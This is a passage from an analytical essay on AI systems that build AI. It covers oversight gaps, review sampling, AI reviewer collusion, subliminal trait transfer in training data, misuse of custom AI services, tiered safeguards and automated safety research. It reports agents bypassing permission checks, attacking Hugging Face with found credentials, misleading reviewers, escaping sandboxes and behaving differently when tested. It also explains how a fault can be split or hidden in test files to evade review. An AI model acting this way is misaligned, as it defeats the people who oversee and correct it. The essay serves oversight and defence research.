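These points only partly defend the August report. METR also reviewed a private version and concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration then under way. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Rodriguez describes Anthropic's threshold as the point at which AI speeds up research enough to make two years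 of progress in one. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed it, based on her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy.

McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace in the coming weeks, including its position under that policy. The analysis would be most useful if it included the calculation METR had to leave out, or at least an estimate of how fast the research would go without AI. Otherwise, Anthropic could accept METR's doubling and still maintain that AI was not responsible for all of it.

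### Whether the pace will keep rising

METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

Some people have extended the recent trends anyway. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's figures on research led by Claude and concluded that Claude could lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. In February, before most of the evidence from Anthropic existed, Kwa used a simple eight-parameter model to forecast 99 per cent automation of AI research in about 2032.

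Todd extrapolates the share of work that AI does. In the feedback model, that share can approach 100 per cent without runaway progress, because the pace also depends on the returns to research and the supply of computing power. The share could also level off before it reaches 100 per cent, since the last tasks that AI takes over may be the ones that most need judgement or the largest experiments.

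A doubling of the pace over one year is consistent with two different futures. AI may have given Anthropic a single large boost by reducing the work needed for coding and routine experiments, in which case the company would keep making about two years of progress, at the old pace, every year. Or each model may be speeding up the development of the next, in which case that figure would rise to three or four. The confidence interval on the 1.9 estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so a rise from 1.9 to 2.5 next year could easily be indistinguishable from estimation error.

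Chan and colleagues propose measurements that could show the difference earlier. With each new model, a company could run controlled trials comparing how researchers do similar tasks with and without AI. It could also record how it divides its computing power and how researchers spend their time. If researchers spent more of their day waiting for chips while the benefit from each new model shrank, computing power would be the likely limit. If the benefit kept growing on messy research as well as on neat tasks, that would be evidence against Naam's view and for a loop that can continue.

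## What people can check when AI builds AI

METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models twice as fast, which would halve the time it has to examine each model before the next one arrives. AI also produces much of the code and many of the experiments that people should examine. People can check an AI builder when they give it an order, while it develops the service, when it delivers the service, and once the service is in use.

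### Four points for checking

An order is usually short enough to read in full, and it is easy to correct. A careful reader at the insurer would see that "keep the cost of claims down" sets no budget or end date and forbids nothing. But the reader can't see how the builder will interpret the words. When the builder orders a part for itself, such as the photograph analyser inside the fraud detector, there may be no human reader.

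To check development, people look at code, training data, experiments and the agents' written reasoning. Some faults are visible only in this material. The OpenAI agent that copied a software package instead of recreating it delivered a working product, and only the record of its work revealed the copying. But there is far too much of this material to read, and it can be misleading. Chan and colleagues note that models sometimes invent reasons for their actions after the fact.

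Testers can run the finished service on thousands of cases chosen by people who had no part in building it. They can find faults this way without knowing the cause, but they will miss any situation that nobody thought to include, such as the insurer's flooded basements. Deliberate misbehaviour is even harder to find, because leading models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them.

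Once the service is in use, the insurer can track how often adjusters overrule it and how often claimants win appeals. Those figures would reveal the hailstorm problem within hours, but not a fraud detector that rejects people too ill to appeal. This check also finds problems only after they have begun to cause harm. If the tool helps to develop AI, that harm may include a flawed successor.

Information from one check improves the others. If the development log shows that the builder trained the sorter only on summer claims, the tester knows to try winter ones and the insurer knows to watch the sorter's work closely when the first frost comes.

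### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues say that people have oversight of AI research to the extent that they understand it and exercise informed control over it. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight the work needs and the oversight it gets. A company's capacity for oversight is different from the oversight it actually carries out, since it may have enough reviewers and good tools but decide that using them takes too long.

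The number of unchecked changes can grow even as oversight improves. Suppose an insurer's AI builder makes 100 changes a week that need a check, and staff check 80 of them. The company then buys a faster builder and better review tools. Now 500 changes a week need a check, and staff check 300. They check almost four times as many changes, but the number left unchecked has risen from 20 to 200.

Automation makes checking more necessary, partly because of this increase in volume. AI may also make more mistakes than people do, or different ones, and outsiders can tamper with its training data. Faster progress raises the stakes of each decision to approve a model, because the next model may be a larger jump in ability.

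Automation can weaken human checking. A company that needs fewer researchers has fewer possible reviewers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge that comes from doing the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they saved little time.

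Automation can also help people check how AI is built. It can free researchers from routine work and give them more time for checking, though they may spend that time making models more capable. AI agents leave extensive logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. Better models may make fewer errors and can power better review tools.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics to find out which effects are stronger. Six mainly track how much research AI does and how fast models improve, while the other eight relate more directly to oversight.

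| Metric | What a company would record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight red-teaming | How often its checks catch a model that testers have told to sabotage research | Doesn't show whether a model would do so unprompted |
| Misalignment tests | How often models deceive, cheat or sabotage in trial settings | Models may recognise the trial |
| High-stakes decisions | How far AI shaped choices such as launching a training run, and who checked its advice | Staff may understate AI's part |
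| Researchers' time | Hours spent reviewing AI's work | Doesn't measure attention |
| Retrospectives | The share of AI's output that proved defective, sorted by the review it received | Some defects never come to light |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Successful concealment lowers the count |
| Headcount | Number and seniority of researchers in each team | Changes for many other reasons |
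| Permission lists | What AI may do without human approval | Software may not enforce the list |

Retrospectives come closest to measuring the gap directly, but they take the most effort. The metrics work best in combination. Suppose a company finds 30 subversion incidents one year and 40 the next. If red-teaming shows that its checks caught 60 per cent of staged attempts in the first year and 80 per cent in the second, the true number was probably about 50 in both years, and the company has become better at finding them. This assumes that real attempts are as easy to catch as staged ones, but they may be harder.

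Open-source AI projects provide public evidence on the direction of the gap, because anyone can see who reviewed what. Bodkin and colleagues studied projects at 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code submitted by the typical regular contributor almost tripled. Throughout that period, another person reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes in which the researchers detected no use of AI. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46 per cent of the 2024 rate for those changes, and to 36 per cent for changes made with AI. Multiplied together, these figures suggest that reviewers write about as many comments as before, spread over almost three times as much code.

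That multiplication is rough, because the figures cover somewhat different sets of changes, and wordier code needs fewer comments per line. The decline is clearer among accounts that submit changes in bulk. The share of their changes that humans reviewed fell from about half to less than 30 per cent, although the fall was smaller in projects that stayed active throughout. Review rates may be higher or lower at companies that keep their code private.

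### What a random sample can find

Since nobody can read everything, a laboratory might review a random sample. If a fraction *p* of all changes is harmful and reviewers read *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one harmful change is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

With one harmful change in 1,000 and 200 reviews, this comes to

*1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18 per cent*

If 1 in 1,000 changes is harmful, the laboratory needs to review about 3,000 changes for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one harmful change, or about 6,000 if reviewers recognise a harmful change only half the time. A clean sample is also weak reassurance. After 200 reviews with no finding, the laboratory can say with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than 15 in every 1,000 of its changes are harmful.

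Reviewers who find one harmful change may still miss others. If ten of 10,000 changes are harmful, reviewers who check 3,000 at random will find three on average and leave seven. Finding these helps mainly because people then know what to search for.

The formula works only if the reviewed changes are independent of each other, but faults made by AI often come in groups. Suppose each agent in a fleet makes 200 changes, and one agent in 1,000 has a fault that spoils all its work. If reviewers read one change from each of 200 agents, they have the same 18 per cent chance of finding a faulty change as before. If they read all 200 changes by a single agent, which is quicker because they need to learn only one project, the chance is 0.1 per cent.

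A shared blind spot does more damage because extra reviews can't make up for it. If there is a 20 per cent chance that none of the reviewers can recognise this kind of fault, then no number of reviews can raise the chance of finding it above 80 per cent.

An agent that wants its fault to survive can also put it where reviewers rarely look, such as in a test file, or split it among changes that look innocent separately. Reviewers who read a random fifth of all changes have a 20 per cent chance of reading any given change, but only a 4 per cent chance of reading both parts of a fault split in two, and less than a 1 per cent chance of reading all the parts of one split in three. A company can counter this by reviewing whole projects as well as single changes, and by choosing some of what it reviews for its importance rather than at random.

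### How faults pass from builder to product

An AI system that builds AI services can pass its mistakes on to everything it makes and to later AI builders, whereas a mistake that a person makes in a program usually stays in that program.

The simplest way to check a service built by an AI agent is to test it, but the tests can miss errors if the same agent writes them. Suppose the agent wrongly treats a photograph as required for every roof claim and builds a sorter that rejects claims without one. If it also writes the tests, every test claim will include a photograph and the sorter will pass. Running more of these tests won't reveal the error, because they rest on the same false assumption as the sorter.

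Faults can persist when AI systems reuse earlier work. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical coding agents that each bypass a permission check to finish a repair. One keeps no record of the workaround, but the other saves it as a reusable skill, earns a high score and uses the skill in later projects. A new model trained on those projects learns the same workaround, so deleting the saved skill no longer removes the behaviour.

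Scoring can also favour harmful updates. In another of their examples, a builder proposes two updates, one that leads to harmful actions 10 per cent of the time and one that does so 30 per cent of the time, so the average is 20 per cent. If the scorer counts only finished tasks and always picks the second, every accepted update has a rate of 30 per cent, even though nobody asked for harm and the builder's proposals are no more harmful than before.

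*Evolutionary Safety* surveys other researchers' results and reports no new experiments. It distinguishes six ways in which safety can decline over repeated updates.

| Type of decline | Example |
|---|---|
| Drifting intentions | A research agent comes to prefer publishable results to repeated experiments |
| Growing errors | A wrong summary becomes the basis for new skills |
| Contaminated experience | An agent stores a false memory of having permission |
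| Eroding safeguards | Further training makes a model more capable but less likely to refuse harmful requests |
| Distorted selection | A judge revised on past winners overlooks the faults they share |
| Inheritance | A tendency passes to a successor through training data |

The types overlap, and the paper stresses that many of the studies it cites show a single failure rather than one that grew over successive updates. It also names five places where a change can persist: an agent's saved memory and tools, the model itself, the tests and feedback, the computing equipment, and the procedure for making later updates. The update procedure matters most for oversight, because a bad skill affects the tasks that use it, while a weaker rule for approving skills lets in many more bad ones.

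Gong and colleagues would look for such changes in individual versions, each accepted update, long runs of updates, and the family tree of everything derived from a version. Long runs need separate attention because small losses in safety add up. Suppose testers accept any update that raises the rate of harmful actions by less than half a percentage point, because their tests can't detect a smaller change. Twenty such updates can raise the rate by almost ten points without failing a test. Comparing the twentieth version with the first would reveal the increase.

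### Traits hidden in training data

Reading the training data may not reveal what a model will learn from it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect that they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe and repeat the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
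2. They throw away every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. They train a "student" on the remaining lists. The student starts as the same model as the teacher, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names the cat, although it was trained only on numbers. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and, for four animals, in a small open Qwen model.

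One explanation is that an instruction about cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher is likely to produce, and that a student built the same way matches those changes most easily by becoming more likely to favour cats. The signal can be concentrated in a few tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. In data from a teacher prompted to give malicious responses, *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that five tokens carried about 71 per cent of the measurable signal in an average sequence.

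Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues consider it a fragile by-product of low-rank adaptation, a method that saves computing by training a small add-on and leaving the original model unchanged. In their tests, the effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained the whole model. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute the first result. They tuned the training speed separately for each add-on size and found that the smallest add-ons transmitted the preference best. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a student trained in full.

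The 3 per cent figure is less reassuring than it looks, because Feng and colleagues also found that more data strengthens the effect. Full training needs far more data than a small add-on does, but large laboratories have far more available. Penalties that keep a model close to its original state also strengthened the transfer, so a developer who uses them to avoid side effects could make this one worse.

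Nief and colleagues found that the trait can depend on the wording of the student's standing instructions. One student, trained under an instruction that called it ChatGPT, named the wolf 98 per cent of the time when tested with the same instruction, but only 13 per cent of the time with no instruction. The untrained model named it 9 per cent of the time. They take this as a sign of fragility. It also means that a tester checking the student without the training instruction would have found almost nothing.

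Filtering the data offers limited protection. In a related effect called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary questions and researchers remove every answer that mentions its preference, but a student trained on the remaining answers can still pick up that preference. Jürß and Liò (2026) report in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* that every filter tested so far has failed to remove or spot such a bias dependably, even when the defender knows which bias to expect. They compare the answers with clean ones to infer the topic of the bias. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scores 0.83 if the defender knows which model was the teacher and 0.46 otherwise. A company that records which model wrote each dataset would therefore be better able to identify these biases.

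Most of these experiments concern simple preferences, such as a liking for cats, rather than anything like a plan to sabotage research. Transfer is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model. The risk is therefore greatest when a laboratory uses one version of a model to write training data for the next version, or when an insurer's builder trains several services from the same foundation model that the builder runs on. A successor trained from scratch should inherit less, though Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different models.

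### Asking people to explain the work

The metrics that Chan and colleagues propose don't establish when a laboratory should stop. Bodkin and colleagues suggest requiring the people responsible for a piece of research to be able to explain it, and delaying any release that depends on it until they can.

In a proposed comprehension audit, an outside auditor with long-term access to the laboratory picks a contribution, such as a new training method or a set of experiments. After studying it, the auditor calls in the people responsible at short notice to answer questions for perhaps 90 minutes without help from AI. Between them, they must know in depth the design, how the code behaves and why they made their decisions, and they must be familiar with the results. The auditor gives a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After repeated failures, the whole unit can be suspended from releasing anything,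 and the staff can appeal.

Random audits are better at detecting a loss of understanding than at finding a single harmful change, because a loss of understanding is likely to affect many contributions. If the people responsible can't explain a quarter of their contributions, 17 random audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one they can't explain. If they can't explain 5 per cent, auditors need 90 audits for the same chance.

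No laboratory has tried the method. Staff could study the code the night before the test, so the notice is short and the auditor looks for evidence that they understood the work when they approved it. An auditor who depends on the laboratory for income or access may hesitate to fail it. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which is roughly what auditors would need, but neither has promised to let evaluators test its staff's understanding.

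Even a perfect audit would miss important faults. Researchers can understand a design thoroughly and still overlook one line that an agent wrote to deceive them. The audit also doesn't require them to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, which is reasonable because nobody in the field can fully do so. It can therefore miss traits that a model inherits through its training data.

### AI reviewers and the risk of collusion

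An AI reviewer can, at least in principle, read every change. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of harmful changes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. If ten out of 10,000 changes are harmful, it flags about 109, of which nine are harmful. A person can read those 109 carefully and will find most of the harmful changes, whereas reviewing 3,000 changes at random would find less than a third of them.

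AI reviewers might collude with the systems they review, though Drexler argues that such collusion is fragile. It is easiest among a few similar systems that deal with one another repeatedly, can see what the others do, and can succeed even if some of them do not take part. Developers can reverse each of these conditions by using many different reviewers, giving them opposing objectives and separate information, wiping their memory between jobs, and letting a single objection stop a proposal.

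Drexler argues that developers have ordinary reasons to use varied proposals and independent critics, because both improve the answers. Some theorists imagine superintelligent systems that infer one another's existence and coordinate without communicating. Drexler replies that systems capable of this would also infer that other systems unlike them exist, including critics with opposing roles, and would see that a shared deception was risky.

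The force of the argument depends on how independent the reviewers are. Suppose each of 20 reviewers has a 10 per cent chance of reporting a deception. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is

*1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 per cent*

If they are copies that always decide alike, it remains 10 per cent. OpenAI's agents in July 2026 were numerous, as Drexler recommends, but nearly all were copies of one model with a shared message board, and the few that refused to join the attack couldn't stop it by refusing. Their cooperation shows that large numbers give little protection without the other measures Drexler recommends. It doesn't refute his argument, because the test met most of his conditions for easy collusion.

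Reviewers can also fail together without colluding. If two models learned from much the same data, both may miss the same flaw in a piece of code. For this reason, Gong and colleagues warn that using a different verifier doesn't guarantee independence. Only a few companies make the best models, and they may train them in similar ways, so a laboratory that wants 20 independent reviewers may struggle to find three. The laboratory can estimate how often its reviewers fail together by planting known faults and counting how many they all miss.

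### Tests the builder can't change

An AI builder that can edit its own tests can make any product pass them. Gong and colleagues would therefore separate the power to propose an update from the power to approve it. A coding agent could suggest new skills but could not alter the security tests or extend its own permissions. Changing the tests would require approval from someone the proposed update couldn't replace.

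Keeping one set of tests unchanged also lets people compare versions. If a new model scores better on a revised test, either the model has improved or the test has become easier. People can distinguish the two by running the old and new models on both tests.

Fixed tests become less useful over time because their questions leak into training data and new models fail in ways the old questions don't cover. A laboratory needs new tests to find unfamiliar faults and old tests to measure change, and it should report the two sets of results separately. A fault found by a new test may have been present for years, and the laboratory can check this by running the test on saved copies of earlier models.

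When a test finds an inherited fault, someone has to trace where it has spread. If the insurer learns that its photograph analyser misreads wet roofs, it must find every service that used the analyser and every model trained on those services' decisions. Without a record of these connections, replacing the analyser leaves the error in an unknown number of other systems.

### How light the oversight of research can be

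Drexler is probably right that basic research can run without a person approving every experiment. Most experiments fail or lead nowhere, and a ten-second approval causes delay without adding much understanding.

His argument is weaker on what outside monitors would notice. They could discover agents setting up an unauthorised message board, if someone acted on the signs. They would probably miss a preference passed to a student model through lists of numbers, because that student would look as capable as any other. Research products are also used immediately in the next round of research, so a fault can pass through several rounds before any outside client encounters it.

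Light oversight is therefore defensible for individual experiments, but not when a result becomes part of the research system. Before a new model starts writing training data, reviewing code or approving updates, people outside the project should test it against fixed references, and someone in the laboratory should be able to explain how the model was developed. Gong and colleagues similarly argue that checks should be stricter for changes that have wider effects and are harder to undo.

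This delays research less than human approval inside the loop, because research can continue on the old model during the tests. But if the tests take two weeks and the laboratory produces four new research models a year, it spends about 15 per cent of the year working with a model it could already have replaced. If progress doubles and the laboratory produces eight, the share rises to 31 per cent. Each speed-up gives the laboratory a stronger reason to shorten the tests, unless testing becomes faster at the same rate.

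## Harmful and protective services built on demand

Laboratory tests look for unintended faults, but a service-building AI can also work perfectly for a customer who wants to do harm. Drexler expected this and titled one chapter of his report "The AI-services model brings ample risks".

His list begins with dangerous agents, which even a harmless AI system can build on request. Bad actors could also use AI services to cause harm deliberately.

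Some of the risks involve no malice. A service that helps one company may ruin another's business, put people out of work or weaken a country's defences, and both sides may have legitimate interests. Other services, such as addictive games and messages tuned for appeal without regard for truth, please the people they harm, so providers can't expect many complaints. Drexler calls the policy questions here potentially intractable.

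Drexler also lists unplanned agent-like behaviour that could emerge among connected services. Anthropic found a related effect in teams of AI agents, which produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do.

### What a custom system adds to misuse

Suppose a fraudster wants 1,000 false insurance claims. If he asks a general assistant to write them one at a time, a filter that stops 99 per cent of such requests leaves him with about ten. If he orders a system that writes false claims, the order has only a 1 per cent chance of passing the filter, but one success gives him all 1,000. With 50 reworded orders, his chance of at least one success is

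*1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39 per cent*

The provider can cut this to about 5 per cent by closing his account after five blocked orders, as long as he can't easily open another.

Once a user has the finished system on his own computer, the builder's filters no longer apply. The provider has no log of what he does with it and can't switch it off. He can also sell copies to people whose own orders would have been refused. Drexler lists as an advantage of machine learning that a trained skill spreads "at the cost of a software download", but a skill at fraud spreads just as easily.

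Someone can also copy an existing service instead of asking an AI system to build one. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. This can transfer much of the original model's ability without the filters around it. TechSpot reports that Anthropic built its Fable 5 model to detect users who collect answers on a large scale.

An order for an AI service gives the provider more information than a single question does. A good builder asks what the system is for, what data it will receive and how the customer will judge it. A fraudster has to invent consistent answers or accept a system that suits his purpose less well.

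### Narrow and broad orders

An insurer's fraud team might order a tool that predicts which claims the insurer will pay without a human check, to find gaps in the company's controls. A fraudster could order the same tool to exploit those gaps. Because the specification is the same in both cases, the provider has to look at who is ordering and where the tool will run.

A buyer can also divide a harmful system into harmless parts. One provider builds the prediction tool, another builds a program that fills in forms, and a third builds one that rewrites text in different styles. Each order looks like a request for ordinary office software. Testing the components one by one, as Drexler recommends, won't reveal how the buyer plans to combine them.

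A broad research assistant can do all three jobs and thousands of legitimate ones. Refusing to build it would deny it to every honest customer, so the provider has to judge individual uses. The provider can do this only while the assistant runs on computers the provider controls.

| Where the provider can refuse | What it can judge | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The buyer's identity and stated purpose | Lies, and orders divided among several providers |
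| Training resources | Who wants a lot of computing power, and for how long | Small specialised models |
| Release | What the finished system does in tests | Uses that the testers didn't think of |
| Use | Actual requests and patterns over time | Anything on the buyer's own computer |

A provider loses least by refusing a service when it is ordered, but it learns most about how the service is used after people start using it. A cautious provider would therefore sell access to a sensitive service rather than hand over the software, so that it could see how the service is used. It would also need the builder to apply the same rules to components the builder orders for itself, such as the insurer's photograph analyser.

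### One model with two sets of safeguards

In June 2026, Anthropic began selling one model in two versions, Fable and Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Mythos has some safeguards lifted and at first went only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the November versions, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, while organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

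Fable's classifiers, programs that detect certain kinds of request, block high-risk hacking tasks and most biology research, and an older Claude model answers instead (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers and government and corporate partners. In September, OpenAI said it would limit the full cyber functions of its GPT-6 Astra model to a small group of testers.

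Most of the public evidence that these tiers work comes from the companies. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* relays Anthropic's statements that the fallback to an older model occurs in under 5 per cent of sessions and that testing found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single trick that defeats the safeguards generally. The low fallback rate shows that most customers rarely notice the safeguards. The jailbreak result is more relevant to safety, but a fraudster needs only one trick that works for his own purpose.

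Anthropic also recorded about 55 per cent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with the previous version, and says the safeguards are just as robust. The drop in blocks does not show whether they are. If the old version blocked 1,000 requests, 50 of them dangerous, the new version would block about 450, which could include all 50 dangerous requests or only 20. Outside testers could check Anthropic's claim by sending both versions the same set of requests known to be dangerous.

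The restricted version depends on vetting and monitoring. Vetting establishes that an organization has a good reason to use Mythos, but not what each employee will do with it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the company keeps Mythos data for 30 days by default to look for misuse. Eligible cybersecurity customers who already had an agreement that Anthropic would store none of their data can keep that agreement for now. Anthropic plans to offer them automated monitoring of records stored on their own systems. Until then, it will have less information if one of these customers misuses the model.

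### Getting safe builders from unsafe ones

The same ability to build on demand can produce protection. Drexler considers a near-worst case in which the only systems good at developing AI are opaque and possibly hostile. He argues that people could still use them to get a safe builder:

1. Researchers return to a saved copy from before the systems became dangerous.
2. They repeat the development with different data and designs, which gives them several competing systems.
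3. They have these systems compete to produce the most compact "learning kernel", a program that can learn a wide range of test tasks once it receives data and computing power.
4. They train the winning kernel on data they have chosen.

The competitors try to make this score as low as possible:

*score = L + wR*

*L* is the number of bits needed to describe the kernel, *R* is the computing it uses while learning, and the weight *w* is small. A map of the laboratory's network would add bits to a kernel without helping it learn chess or chemistry, so a rival kernel without the map wins. Drexler expects this pressure to remove almost all knowledge of the world from the kernel, and with it any basis for a plan against people.

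Drexler's argument is convincing about the kernel but less so about what the kernel becomes. His test tasks include translation and strategic planning, and the data for those would contain a great deal of information about people. A kernel with no information about the world also can't detect harmful orders, so someone would have to add safeguards later, and anyone who stole the kernel could leave them out. He offers the scheme as an example and says many variations would work.

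### Preparing defences before the threat

Drexler also argues that a well-prepared world could live with superintelligent agents that don't share human values. Bostrom describes "superpowers" such an agent might have, including hacking, strategy and social manipulation. He defines a superpower as an ability that far exceeds everyone else's combined, so only one agent at a time can have a particular superpower. Drexler concludes that a superintelligent agent would have no superpowers in a world where others already had superintelligent services.

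The defenders would begin with a design contest in which some AI systems invent attacks and others invent defences. To leave a wide margin, the simulations would favour the attackers in quality but give the defenders far greater resources. The defenders would then build the winning defences in advance, watch for dangerous physical capabilities and intervene where necessary. Drexler notes that some operating systems already have mathematical proofs of security. Such proofs cover the software but don't stop someone with a stolen password. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they used login credentials they had found.

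Drexler says his sketch leaves out the politics. Someone would have to run the surveillance, and rivals would have to believe the systems were purely defensive. He also assumes that the defenders can prepare without opposition, which requires them to get the best tools first.

Restricted access gives some defenders that head start. In a test on 1,829 published software flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent, compared with 81.3 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 without safeguards. Mozilla uses Claude models to find flaws in its Firefox browser. One of its engineers told Help Net Security that each round has left fewer and subtler bugs, but also that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1. Firefox is becoming safer against any given model, but each new model finds flaws that the last one missed, so Mozilla has to search with each new model before attackers get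 something equally good.

### Agents that repair other models

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI can do some of the research that makes models safer. It studied ten failures, including deception, flattery, leaking private information and giving in to jailbreaks, each in a small open model that showed it clearly.

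Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor checked the code, and the agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions. On each test, the score was the share of the gap to perfection that the method closed:

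*closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)*

A model that improves from 40 to 70 per cent honest answers closes half the gap to 100 per cent. The agents had three to five tests for each failure, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the results. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third therefore scored zero.

The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, according to Anthropic. They also improved results for all ten failures on a test the agents had never seen, and they kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger.

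The agents' results are hard to compare with those of human researchers. The agents' best method closed 85 per cent of the deception gap, while the average proposal from six human researchers closed 20 per cent. The agents' best result was only 20 per cent better than the best human one. Across seven of the failures, 28 researchers contributed 30 ideas, with up to eight hours for each. They couldn't see results and try again, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods each had a typical random error of three points, the top score would be about eight points too high.

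The study is more informative about how people and agents could divide the work. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. People contributed most by choosing the tests. In a run with only one test, the agents did not produce a method that worked more widely.

The repairs also reduced models' ability to follow instructions in all ten cases. In five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points, which would be noticeable in a product. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their samples were too small to detect losses below roughly 11 to 13 points.

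A laboratory would eventually want AI to align its own successors. To test whether it can, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. It needed only about 2,400 examples, but the early version had already received some safety training. The result is encouraging for small steps in capability, but it doesn't show that a weak model can align a much stronger one.

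The researchers flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating. In most of these, an agent reran the same method hoping for a lucky score, but in eight an agent tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result. Monitoring was easy because Opus 4.8 still tends to write down its intentions. AISI looked for deliberate research sabotage by three older Anthropic models and found none, but warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success.

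The experiment also shows that a provider can achieve little by refusing computing power, because half an hour on one chip was enough to change a small model's behaviour substantially. Anthropic has published the software that runs the agents, and the same procedure could train a model for something other than safety if the score were changed.

### Repeated rounds of attack and repair

*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of research into a cycle. Automated attackers first look for prompts that make a model give harmful answers. An AI research agent then helps choose how to train the model against those attacks, starting with small trials. In the next round, the attackers target the most successful version.

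A new version is accepted only if it resists attacks better than the previous version and its scores for answering harmless questions and following instructions are each no more than three percentage points below the original model's. Comparing these scores with the original model's, rather than the previous version's, prevents small losses from adding up over many rounds. In one case, a round of training cut successful attacks, but the model's instruction-following score fell from 98 to 92 per cent. That version was rejected, and further training brought the score back to 96.

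The researchers tested four models with X-Teaming, a method in which the attacker changes its approach over several turns of conversation. The training had not included these attacks.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded before | After | Accepted rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 80.5% | 17.0% | 2 |
| Ministral | 100% | 27.7% | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 98.7% | 37.7% | 3 |
| Safin | 64.8% | 43.4% | 1 |

The average fell from 86 to 31 per cent. This result is the paper's best evidence, because some of its other final tests overlapped with those used to choose the versions. However, an existing training method did equally well on Qwen, and Ministral lost about five points on a science test. Each result comes from a single run. OpenAI's GPT-4o was both the research agent and the judge of whether an attack had succeeded, so the procedure may have favoured repairs whose failures GPT-4o does not detect.

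The cycle stopped after one to three rounds because no further candidate passed the gate, so there is little evidence yet that such a cycle can keep improving safety. The gate was also a rough measure, because it usually checked safety on 128 requests and one more refusal could count as progress.

The same attacks succeeded 57 to 85 per cent of the time against four leading models, including Claude Opus 5 and a version of GPT-5.6. The test did not include Fable or its classifiers, but it shows how risky it would be for a provider to rely only on a model's own refusals.

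### Whether protection keeps pace

Laboratories can make fast progress on a failure they know how to measure. Help Net Security reports a test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weak sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of the scenarios, and Mythos 5.2, which came five months later, did so in 3.1 per cent. However, Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement may therefore be limited to tests.

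Safety research also gets slower feedback than capability research. A developer can see within minutes whether a model solves more programming problems, but some failures may appear only after a model has worked independently for days. Five agents can train 150 versions of a model in 15 hours if each trial takes half an hour, but the same search would take two months if each trial took two days. Chen and colleagues expect safety to keep improving, but perhaps more slowly than capability. If a failure is too new or too rare to have a test, their agents have no score to improve.

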